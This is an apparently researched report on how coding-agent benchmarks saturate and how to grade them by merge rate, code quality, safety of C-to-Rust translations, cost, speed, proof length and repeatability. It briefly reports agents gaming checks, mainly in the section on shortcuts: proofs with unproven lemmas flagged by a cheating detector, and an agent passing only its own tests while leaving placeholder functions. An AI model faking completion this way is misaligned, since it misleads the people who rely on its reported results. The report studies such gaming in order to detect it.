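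The problems are easy tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a common divisor, and models solve nearly all of them in Python. Each agent attempted the same 80 problems in each of four languages. It could run its code any number of times and had three chances per problem to pass six hidden tests.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LiveCodeBench | EsoLang-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
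| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 83.9% | 11.3% |
| Best minus worst (points) | 6.6 | 33.3 | 43.5 | 88.4 |

The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 88.4 points on EsoLang-Bench. Some of the 6.6-point spread may be due to chance, since the best and worst of six equally good agents would differ by almost 5 points on average if their scores varied independently.

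But at least one mainstream test, Terminal-Bench, does separate these agents, with scores that span 33 points. LiveCodeBench has a wider spread of 43.5 points, but almost all of it is due to Haiku 4.5, and the other five agents are within 3.2 points of one another.

#### A hidden difference or another ability

Some evidence suggests that EsoLang-Bench magnifies a general difference in programming ability. It ranks the agents in nearly the same order as Terminal-Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The harness does not explain the gaps at the top, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each solved only one or two fewer of the 80 problems when Sharma and colleagues moved them to OpenCode.

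Other results point to a more specific skill, *metaprogramming*. The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29.

The researchers also tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and the same number with written advice on how to approach them. With a small library of working Python helper code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's runs and containing no solutions, it solved 64, as many as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, while Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

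The gap between Sonnet and Opus in Brainfuck came mostly from whether the agent could build a code generator. Brainfuck alone accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between their overall scores. Building such a generator is a real engineering skill that might well matter to a company with its own unusual programming language, but someone who fixes bugs in ordinary Python projects will seldom need it.

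The test procedure also exaggerates the spread, because an agent keeps its files from one problem to the next, and a good generator written early can solve dozens of later problems. The 80 results are therefore far from independent, and the published error margins are too narrow because they assume independence. But the order of the agents was stable over three sessions.

Kimi K2.5's last-place result may come from a different model, because the study's settings table gives the identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which appears to be an earlier model. Without Kimi, the spread is still 75 points.

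Two benchmarks can demand different things even when they have the same label. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared the reference solutions for 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. They measured how widely each change was spread over the project, how much of it was new code, and how central and complex the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes.

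EsoLang-Bench therefore shows that agents with similar SWE-bench Verified scores can differ widely in programming ability, but it does not show that SWE-bench Verified missed a difference in how well they fix bugs. Results on harder bug-fixing tasks would be better evidence of that, and such tasks do separate the leading models more. The scores of the four models from Anthropic's table span 14.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 26.1 on SWE-bench Pro, and the models rank in the same order on both.

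EsoLang-Bench will not separate the best agents for long either. GPT-5.4 failed one problem out of 320.

### Signs, checks and false alarms

| Sign | How to check it | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The top scores are within measurement error | Compare the leaders task by task, over several runs and in a second harness | There are too few tasks, the leaders are versions of one model, or a shared harness holds them back |
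| A plain baseline is level with the specialised tools | Run both with the same model, information and budget | The baseline has a newer model or extra help |
| Changing the model matters more than changing the tool | Run several models in several tools | The models differ widely and the tools hardly differ |
| Repeated runs reorder the systems | Rerun every system and compare the whole rankings | Only close neighbours change places |
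| Most remaining failures are grading faults | Audit the tasks, and check passes as well as failures | Later models pass many of the "impossible" tasks |
| Developers stop reporting the score | Read their reasons and look for independent results | The cause is contamination, cost or a poor result |
| The same systems spread out on another test | Compare the rankings and the skills that the tasks require | The other test measures a different ability |

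## Grading the quality of work that already passes

In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 passed 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified. It is tempting to conclude that AI systems can now fix almost any ordinary bug, but this only follows if three things are true:

- The passes are genuine. A system that passes has done the work, and has not remembered the answer or slipped past the tests.
- The tests capture what matters, so that somebody could use work that passes.
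- The tasks represent the real work, so that success on them carries over to the jobs people need done.

The signs of contamination on SWE-bench Verified are one reason to doubt that every pass is genuine. A pass means even less if the agent wrote the tests. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of translation from C into Rust, had OpenCode translate a C program of about 1,200 lines in one go, using the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The Rust version compiled and passed the 12 tests the agent had written, but the original program had about 450 tests. Only 64% of the functions were complete, seven were missing and six were empty placeholders.

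Success on these tasks may also not carry over to other work. Django, a web framework, supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models already trained on transcripts of agents fixing bugs of this kind. If the training had made them better programmers, they should also have improved at other work on Django, such as writing a missing function or finishing a half-written one. They improved little or not at all there or on LiveCodeBench's self-contained programming problems.

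These models were small and worked without a harness, even though they had learned to fix bugs with one. Shibaev and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of leading models usually report gains on many benchmarks at once. The result is therefore a warning about small models tuned for one benchmark, but much weaker evidence about a model like Mythos 5.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

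The most direct evidence on whether the tests capture what matters comes from August 2025, when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours. Running in a simple loop, the model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, excluding runs in which it had found the human solution online.

METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand for incorrect behaviour, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in the code. None was ready to merge into the project's official code.

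However, only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The passing submissions also still had some value, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

METR's own staff made those judgements. For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

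Some maintainers may be unusually strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted 68% of the human ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the models' average merge rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Its published figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing AI patches, which is 55% of the rate for human patches.

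The share of passing AI patches that fall short is uncertain because the adjustment depends on only 47 human patches. By the usual margin-of-error formula, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55% to 81%. The share of AI patches that fall short would then be between a third and slightly over a half. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Besides objecting to style, the maintainers judged that some patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, so some of the passes were wrong even by the benchmark's own standard. METR also tried a more lenient rule, which counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and found about the same gap.

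Some features of the study worked against the models. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after review. Maintainers might also have recognised a human patch from the project's history. However, METR helped the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing submissions in 2025. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models are unable to write mergeable code.

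METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. In the same benchmark, OpenAI audited tasks that its model had struggled with and found far more faulty tests, so METR's assumption is probably less reliable for the hardest tasks.

It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so maintainers might well accept a larger share of Mythos 5's patches.

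### Benchmarks that grade more than the pass rate

If maintainers reject many patches that pass, benchmarks could grade what the maintainers look for, but few do so yet. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks from the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They found enough information to analyse the scoring of eight. Seven report a pass rate. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, has agents build web applications and tests a set of workflows in each. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the score is the average share of workflows that pass. Only two, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, also grade solutions against a *rubric*, a list of explicit quality criteria.

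FrontierCode comes close to automating METR's review. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and decided what an acceptable solution must do. The rubric includes test quality, whether the change stays within scope and whether it follows the project's conventions. A language model judges the criteria that a program cannot check. Each criterion has a weight, but a solution that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero.

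### Translating C into Rust

The case for grading quality is especially clear in C-to-Rust translation, because a translation can pass every test without achieving its purpose.

C leaves memory management to the programmer. A C program may write past the end of an array or keep using memory it has released, and attackers can exploit these mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects code that could make these mistakes, except where the programmer uses the keyword `unsafe`, which permits operations the compiler cannot check.

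C2Rust, a translator that follows fixed rules and uses no language model, converts C line by line into Rust that is unsafe almost throughout. Its output usually behaves like the original, but it also keeps many of the memory errors that the translation was meant to remove.

DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes a programme, known as TRACTOR, to automate this work. DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and its goal is code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. Six teams are building translators, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests them. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, set out the laboratory's measures, which are correctness, safety, idiomatic style and performance. (Performance covers the speed of the translator and the speed and memory use of the translated program.)

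To check correctness, the laboratory runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compares their printed output and exit codes. If the test case is a library, the laboratory also compares the data it returns to the calling program. The Rust version must match the C version even where the C code has a bug.

This rule can conflict with safety. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, describes a C program that copies a password into an eight-character space without checking that it fits. A long enough input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. When Wallach asked Gemini for a safe translation, the Rust version just compared the two passwords, which removed the flaw. A user would plainly want this, although the two programs now behave differently.

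TRACTOR's automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger errors of this kind, and the laboratory assesses those inputs separately. Other differences still count as failures. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) lists nine failures in which the Rust program arguably handled its input better than the original. In two of them, the C program silently cut off long input and the Rust program read all of it.

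### Counting unsafe operations

The share of lines inside unsafe code, an obvious measure of safety, depends on how the programmer arranges the code. Suppose a function has 100 lines, and one of them follows a *raw pointer*, a memory address that the compiler cannot check. The count of unsafe lines is 100 if the programmer marks the whole function unsafe but 1 if they mark only that line, although the program does the same thing either way.

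The laboratory instead counts the operations that need unsafe code. A modified Rust compiler lists each one, including uses of raw pointers, calls to unsafe functions and uses of mutable global variables. In the example, the count is 1 either way.

A count of zero unsafe operations is not always possible. TRACTOR requires a translated library to be a drop-in replacement for the original, so that owners can replace a large system piece by piece. The remaining C code will pass raw pointers to the Rust library, which has to use unsafe operations to read them. A complete program doesn't have to accept raw pointers from C code, but some of its unsafe operations may still be justified, and the tool can't identify which ones.

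Schesch and Ernst's system, ACTOR, gives general-purpose coding agents detailed instructions for translating C. About half of the code it produced for TRACTOR, which requires the result to work with C, was unsafe, compared with about 1% on CRUST-Bench, which supplies Rust interfaces and does not have this requirement. Schesch and Ernst trace most of the unsafe code to the requirement, though the benchmarks also use different programs, which may explain some of the difference.

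The usual way to minimise unsafe code is to write the logic as a safe function and put an unsafe wrapper around it that only converts the data C passes in. Okhravi and colleagues found that one team's translator had produced both, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function, so only the unsafe code ran.

The wrapper's unsafe operations still appear in the count, but a reviewer may wrongly excuse them as unavoidable when working with C. Someone has to read the code to find out whether a wrapper only converts data, so the laboratory publishes the counts with a description of what the unsafe code does.

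A translation can also be entirely safe and still not work. Intel's translator forbids unsafe code in the main translation and puts the wrappers in separate files. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, used it to translate a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library version of Git, and deliberately left the existing tests out of the process. It produced about 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled without any unsafe code. The tool's help command worked, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. The translator had compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents, and it had left several file functions as placeholders.

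Repairing the main faults took about eight hours of human work and $6.50 in model fees, so the translation was still valuable. But if it had been graded on safety alone, the broken version would have received full marks.

### Grading idiomatic style

*Idiomatic* code follows the customs of its language, which makes it easier for other programmers to read and change. The laboratory measures this partly by machine. It counts warnings from the compiler and from Clippy, a *linter* (a program that flags doubtful style and likely mistakes). It also calculates *cyclomatic complexity*, which starts at 1 for each function and rises by 1 for every branch or loop.

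People then grade the code from 1 to 5 on six aspects:

- the structure of the project
- how the code handles ownership, Rust's system for deciding which part of a program is responsible for a piece of memory
- how it deals with errors and unsafe operations
- its use of types
- its control flow
- its naming and documentation

A grade of 1 means a reviewer would reject the code outright, 3 means it is mostly correct with occasional lapses, and 5 means it could serve as a teaching example. Certain serious linter warnings cap the error-handling grade at 2, however good the rest looks.

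Okhravi and colleagues recommend that graders first study the C program and agree on how a skilled developer would translate it. The graders then score the translation independently, write down their reasons and discuss any large disagreements. Agreeing on a standard before seeing the translation helps avoid the bias that was possible when CORE-Bench's makers regraded its tasks.

### What the TRACTOR results show

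The laboratory's first evaluation used Battery 01, a set of small programs that avoid the hardest features of C. According to *ORBIT*, the six teams' translators had an average pass rate of 82.2%, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. Wallach thought it was too early to say that any team was winning.

Schesch and Ernst come closest to providing a general-agent baseline. They ran ACTOR's instructions in three general-purpose harnesses, Kiro, Claude Code and Codex, on 338 test cases. But 128 of these cases are the same program, the cryptographic library SPHINCS+, with different settings, so the third column of this table leaves them out.

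| Translator | Passed, of 338 | Passed without SPHINCS+, of 210 | Unsafe share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR in Kiro | 325 (96.2%) | 197 (93.8%) | 50% |
| ACTOR in Claude Code | 319 (94.4%) | 203 (96.7%) | 53% |
| ACTOR in Codex | 244 (72.2%) | 200 (95.2%) | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 (60.4%) | 204 (97.1%) | 70% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 (11.8%) | 40 (19.0%) | 2% |

The agents seem far better than C2Rust across the full set of 338 cases, but C2Rust is level with them when SPHINCS+ is excluded. C2Rust failed all 128 versions of SPHINCS+, which make up 38% of the benchmark, because the program declares one function in two conflicting ways.

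On the other 210 cases, the top four translators cannot be ranked by correctness, but they differ a good deal in how much unsafe code they produce. However, the share of unsafe code can mislead when translators complete different programs. SmartC2Rust, a specialised tool that uses a language model, has by far the lowest share, but only because the figure leaves out the many programs it could not translate.

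ACTOR's runs are not quite plain baselines, because its instructions are specific to C and Rust and include a second stage in which the agent tests its own translation. Schesch and Ernst also tuned the instructions on the programs they used for the evaluation. When they removed the special guidance, Claude Code passed only 171 of the 338 cases.

That run is not a fair baseline either, because some of the guidance describes what the task requires, such as producing a library that C can call, which an agent can't learn from the C code. When the agent had instructions meant for complete programs, it passed only 4 of 149 library cases. A fair baseline would include the requirements but not the advice on how to meet them.

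TRACTOR is therefore not known to be saturated. Several translators score close to the maximum on small programs, but the laboratory also tried six new translators on the full libgit2, which has around 100,000 lines. Schesch and Ernst report that only one, ACTOR, produced anything close to correct. ACTOR also received the best grade for style, 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the next best. Schesch and Ernst have an interest in this result, but the laboratory chose the program and ran the test.

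### Extending the same program step by step

Maintainers care about code quality largely because somebody will have to change the code later. SlopCodeBench tests this by having an agent write a program from a specification and then extend its own code as new requirements arrive one step at a time. The specifications describe what the program should do and leave its internal design to the agent, so a poor early decision can make every later step harder.

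The benchmark's core checks cover the main behaviour a step asks for. Its strict rule requires the program to pass every check for the step, including those for unusual inputs and error handling, as well as all the checks from earlier steps. Leading agents pass about 70% of the core checks but only about 15% under the strict rule.

Much of that gap could come from the rule itself. If a step has 20 independent checks and an agent has a 91% chance of passing each one, it will pass all 20 only about 15% of the time. An agent that breaks something in the first step and never repairs it will also fail the strict rule at every later step. The 15% is a sensible figure for someone who needs the whole program to work, but it doesn't mean that 85% of the work was bad.

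The strict rule still tests behaviour, so SlopCodeBench also measures the code itself by tracking two kinds of decay from one step to the next. *Verbosity* is the share of the code that is redundant or duplicated. *Structural erosion* is the share of the program's total complexity that lies in very complex functions. Erosion rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one huge function instead of dividing the work among several smaller ones.

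Both measures need a comparison with human code, because some growth in complexity is normal when a program gains features. Neither measure alone shows that the program has become harder to change.

### Objections to quality scores

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a patch should be merged. METR's maintainers would have sent back about a third of the human patches, although their own projects had merged them. This is a good reason to include human-written controls and to hide who wrote each patch, as METR did. The reviews are still useful, since the AI patches did much worse with the same maintainers. METR gave each patch to only one maintainer, so its figures do not show how often two would have disagreed. A second, independent review of even a sample of the patches would measure this.

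Automatic measures avoid disagreement but can be consistently wrong. Okhravi and colleagues cite a study by Weimer and others that compared linter warnings with human grades in four groups of programs. Code with more warnings tended to get lower grades, but the relationship was weak.

Some warnings are mistaken. Clippy flags code that writes out the value of pi instead of using Rust's built-in constant, but a faithful translation may need the exact digits from the C program. Programmers can switch off such a warning and are expected to explain why. Okhravi and colleagues have also seen translations with warnings switched off for the whole project, which lowers the count without improving the code. Linter counts are therefore better for finding code that a person should look at than for ranking tools.

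Combining several measures into one score requires weights, and no choice of weights is obviously right. In the TRACTOR results, ACTOR passed more cases in Claude Code than in Codex (94.4% against 72.2%), but a smaller share of its code was safe (47% against 61%). Claude Code scores higher if an evaluator weights the two percentages equally, but Codex scores higher if safety counts for more than about 61% of the total.

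TRACTOR avoids this problem by reporting each measure separately, which lets users apply their own priorities. FrontierCode's blocking criteria also partly solve it by preventing good style from compensating for broken code, but someone still has to decide which criteria should block.

The most serious objection is that a quality score may measure a different ability from the pass rate. In METR's 2025 study, formatting errors were about as common in submissions that passed the tests (75%) as in those that failed (73%), which is weak evidence for this objection. If they are different abilities, a quality score can rank systems that tie on the pass rate without showing which is better at the original task.

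That matters less when quality is part of the job. A translation into Rust that keeps every memory error fails at its main purpose, and a project cannot use a patch that its maintainers refuse to merge. The same quality score would be nearly irrelevant for a script that someone will run once and delete.

Berndt and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should say what they intend to measure and then provide evidence that the score measures it. They found an explicit statement for only two of the eight benchmarks and had to infer the rest from the tasks. Their study is preliminary, and they stress that it doesn't show any of the benchmarks to be invalid. They list several kinds of evidence that would help:

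- *Content validity*: the criteria cover all the important parts of the ability.
- *Convergent validity*: different measures of the same ability agree with one another.
- *Discriminant validity*: the score is distinct from measures of other abilities.
- *Predictive validity*: the score predicts later results that the ability should affect.

The most useful evidence for a code-quality measure would be that it predicts how easily code can be changed, since the main reason to want clean code is that it should be easier to change. A benchmark like SlopCodeBench could test this by having one fixed agent extend early programs written by several agents. If the programs with less duplication and erosion led to fewer failures in later steps, the measures would capture something that matters to users. If not, a tool that improved its quality score might only be producing code that looks better.

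## Measuring cost, speed and repeatability

A computer can measure what an agent's work cost and how fast the finished program runs, whereas reviewers can disagree about whether code is good. An evaluator can therefore keep a saturated benchmark's tasks and replace pass or fail with a measure that has more room to vary, such as the resources an agent uses, how good a correct answer is on a numerical scale, or how often the agent succeeds when it repeats a task.

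### Cost per solved task

The simplest measure of cost is the total an agent spent on a benchmark divided by the number of tasks it solved. The total has to include failed attempts, because a user pays for those too.

Failed tasks can account for most of the cost of running a benchmark. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested models on 77 command-line tasks that can take hours, and between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. With GPT-6 Astra, solved tasks cost an average of $101 and unsolved tasks $664. The agent sends a longer history back to the model at every step, so later steps in a long run cost more.

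The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, a 44-fold difference. The total bills, about $285 and $30,581, imply that Hunyuan solved around 15 tasks and Astra around 36. Astra's extra tasks therefore cost roughly $1,400 each, and whether that is good value depends on what they are worth to the user. An agent can also lower its cost per solved task by giving up early on difficult tasks.

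Costs are easier to compare on a saturated benchmark because the top systems solve nearly the same tasks. Liu and Han compared harnesses that passed at similar rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the costs for their three harnesses were within 5% of one another.

### The best accuracy at each price

When systems differ in both score and cost, an evaluator can plot one against the other. A system is on the *accuracy-cost curve*, or Pareto frontier, if no other system scores at least as high for less money or higher for the same money.

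*Frontier3DBench* (2026), which has coding agents build 3D objects, scenes and interactive worlds, gives these figures for six of its models:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | On the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 48.56 | $0.27 | yes |
| DeepSeek | 57.45 | $0.45 | yes |
| Sol | 66.02 | $1.01 | yes |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 55.96 | $1.54 | no |
| Astra | 63.85 | $5.58 | no |
| Opus | 62.29 | $21.17 | no |

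Someone who can afford Sol has no reason to choose the three models below it, at least for this kind of work. The choice between DeepSeek and Sol depends on whether another 8.57 points are worth 56 cents a task. These prices exclude earlier failed attempts, so a user who has to retry will pay more.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* joins the points on its curves with straight lines because a user can mix two agents. Sending each task to DeepSeek or Sol at random, with equal probability, would give an expected score of about 61.7 for $0.73 a task. A single agent that cost the same and scored lower would not be worth using. The most expensive model was on the curve for only one of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks.

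The curve is subject to the sampling error in the scores. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks and found that 27 of the 35 steps from one point on the curve to the next were not statistically significant. In one case, the leader cost $170.78 and a run costing $34.16 scored 14.6 percentage points lower. With only 48 tasks, that gap amounts to seven tasks, and it was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The cheaper agent is worth testing on more tasks, but this result does not show that it is as good.

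### Prices change, and somebody sets the budget

A company can change an agent's position on the cost-performance curve by changing its prices, without changing the agent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a published curve may be out of date within months.

Counting tokens instead of dollars avoids this, but it gives a different answer. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the leaderboard's token curve in three of eight benchmarks but on its dollar curve in only one. Silva and colleagues found an even larger difference between two GPT-6 models on Rust proofs. Luna processed 3.8 times as many input tokens as Sol but cost about a fifth as much, because its input tokens were about 18 times cheaper. Users pay in dollars, so dollars are the better unit for choosing a tool today. If evaluators also publish the token counts and the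 price list, readers can recalculate the curve later.

The objection that evaluators choose the budget is harder to answer. Liu and Han rescored their runs with a limit on output tokens, counting any run that had exceeded it as a failure. With a limit of about 7,900 tokens, Claude Code passed 53.5% of tasks, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Without a limit, the three were within 3.2 points of one another, so the limit had mainly ranked them by how much output they produced.

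These agents did not know about the limit and could not economise, so a real limit might have a smaller effect. Still, any single budget favours some agents over others. Reporting scores at several budgets shows whether the ranking depends on the budget.

### Speed as a score

For some work, one correct answer can be much better than another. In *Accelerate Bench*, agents try to make 32 working programs run faster on ordinary processors. The programs are adapted from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions. An agent has eight hours per task and can test its changes any number of times. A separate verifier then runs the final program on inputs the agent has not seen.

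If the program is correct, its reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − T / B)

where T is its running time and B is the original program's. An incorrect program gets zero, and so does one that is no faster. A program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, and one that runs ten times as fast earns 0.9. The agent's score is its average reward over the 32 tasks.

The November 2026 evaluation covered 16 combinations of model and harness. These are the top five and the last:

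| Model and harness | Score | Tasks at least twice as fast | Geometric mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 67.4% | 23 | 3.83× |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 59.4% | 22 | 3.94× |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 49.2% | 16 | 2.42× |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 47.2% | 17 | 2.40× |
| Hy4-Preview, Claude Code | 45.2% | 16 | 2.31× |
| Hy3, Claude Code | 25.5% | 9 | 1.76× |

Ranking the agents by pass rate would have given a different order. Of the 512 programs, 472 were correct, and each agent got between 26 and 32 of its 32 programs right. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 right but scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 got 28 right and scored 42.5%.

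Most of the ranking is uncertain because each agent's score comes from one run per task. Sonnet 5.5 is clearly ahead of every model from another company. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 18.2. Below those two, no agent is significantly ahead of the next one down, and only 64 of the 120 possible pairs of agents differ significantly.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they account only for the choice of tasks. Across three complete runs, scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Timing the same finished programs again moved a score by about 1.5 points. Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore disappear in a rerun. However, Opus's score counts as failures three runs that its provider's safety system stopped, and it scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

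The choice of scale can also change how models rank. Opus 5.5 has a higher geometric mean speed-up than Sonnet 5.5 but a lower score, partly because the reward formula gives little extra credit for very large speed-ups. Going from 10 times as fast to 100 times as fast adds only 0.09 to the reward.

A speed score can also saturate well below 100%. If no correct program can run more than twice as fast as the original, the highest possible score on that task is 0.5. Nobody knows this limit for most of the 32 programs, so a future tie at 75% could mean that the best agents are close to the limit or that they all miss the same improvements.

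GSO, an earlier benchmark, deals with this by basing its speed-up threshold on human experts' improvements to real software (Jain, 2026, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*). The agents tested reached the threshold on fewer than 5% of tasks. The threshold makes the result easy to interpret, but it turns speed back into pass or fail, so it discards differences between agents that both fall short.

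#### Shortcuts and easy gains

An agent that optimises a number may improve it without doing the work. The easiest way to make a program faster, for example, is to leave out part of the calculation. *Accelerate Bench* tested its verifier on eight deliberately invalid programs for two of its tasks, including one that solved only the first of two required problems. The verifier rejected all eight. Four of them had passed tests of individual components and failed only when the verifier ran the whole application, so a verifier that tested only components would have accepted them. The test did not cover the other 30 tasks.

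Agents do try such shortcuts. When Silva and colleagues gave agents a program that detects cheating, it flagged 13% of Sol's proof attempts and 24% of Luna's, mostly because they contained lemmas without a real proof. The agents then replaced most of these with genuine proofs, which is a good reason to check during the work as well as after it.

Agents may also get credit for gains that need no programming skill, such as turning on a compiler option. To test this, the makers tried a fixed set of standard settings on every task without changing any source code. Only GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, became more than 1.25 times as fast. It ran 2.23 times as fast, slightly better than any of GPT-6 Astra's three attempts. Measuring the agents against these improved versions lowers their scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so nearly all of the measured gain came from other changes.

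### The length of a proof

Theorem proving offers a similar way to go beyond pass or fail. A competition called the Lean Refactor Arena starts with proofs that already work and asks for shorter ones. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, describe an entry that reduced 60 proofs from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. (These are Lean's own units of text, such as names and symbols.)

The agent shortened one proof of a 1964 Putnam competition problem from 1,754 tokens to 27. The original was 294 lines long. The agent recognised the result as a case of a theorem already in Lean's mathematics library, and only had to do the arithmetic needed to apply it.

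Length alone would be easy to exploit. Lean has powerful commands that search for a proof automatically, so a two-token proof may leave the computer with far more work. The competition therefore averages three parts:

score = (100 × (1 − L / L₀) + 100 × (1 − H / H₀) + 100 × c / k) / 3

L is the length of the new proof and H is the work Lean does to check it. L₀ and H₀ are the same quantities for the original proof. c is how many of the k other Lean versions accept the new proof. A proof that fails on its main Lean version scores zero.

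Suppose an agent replaces a long proof with a two-token command that triples the checking work. The agent scores almost 100 for length, −200 for checking and 100 for compatibility, an average of about zero. Leaving the proof unchanged would score 33.3.

Rao and colleagues' entry scored 87.88, which is about 82% of the possible improvement over the 33.3 that an unchanged proof gets. The entry passed all 67 compatibility checks, so that part of the score has no room to improve. The score was also very stable, with three runs of the same agent on a smaller practice set scoring 92.36, 92.31 and 92.24.

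This is evidence that proof length leaves room for measurable improvement, but it comes from one team's system and does not show how well the measure separates competing systems. The formula also does not measure whether a person can follow the shorter proof.

The competition's limit of $3 per problem also makes the score depend partly on prices. Rao and colleagues ran the same harness and model twice, the second time on a slower service that charges half as much per token. For the same money, the agent tested 13,429 candidate proofs instead of 7,335, and the score rose by 1.03 points. Budgets can also affect an agent's behaviour. An early version that could reason about its budget stopped after spending less than half of it, so the final version is not given the limit.

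### Success in every attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed *pass^k* for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

If c out of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is

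pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For an agent that solves a task in three of ten attempts, pass@2 is 53%. Only 3 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 is 7%.

Pass^k can make a small difference between good agents look large. Suppose one agent solves every task with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.95, and that attempts are independent:

| Chance of success in one attempt | All five succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
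|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% | over 99.99% |
| 95% | 0.95⁵ = 77% | over 99.99% |

The 5-point gap grows to 18 points under pass^5 and disappears under pass@5. The 18-point gap matters to someone who needs five successes in a row.

Raising single-attempt scores of 90% and 95% to the fifth power gives 59% and 77%, but an evaluator learns nothing new from this. The calculation can't change which score is higher, and it magnifies the error along with the gap. On 500 tasks, the gap is about 3.0 standard errors before the calculation and 3.1 after it.

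#### Why the tasks have to be rerun

The calculation also assumes that every task is equally difficult for the agent. An agent that always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same single-attempt score as one that solves every task with probability 0.9, so repeated runs are needed to distinguish them. The first agent has a pass^5 of 90%, compared with 59% for the second.

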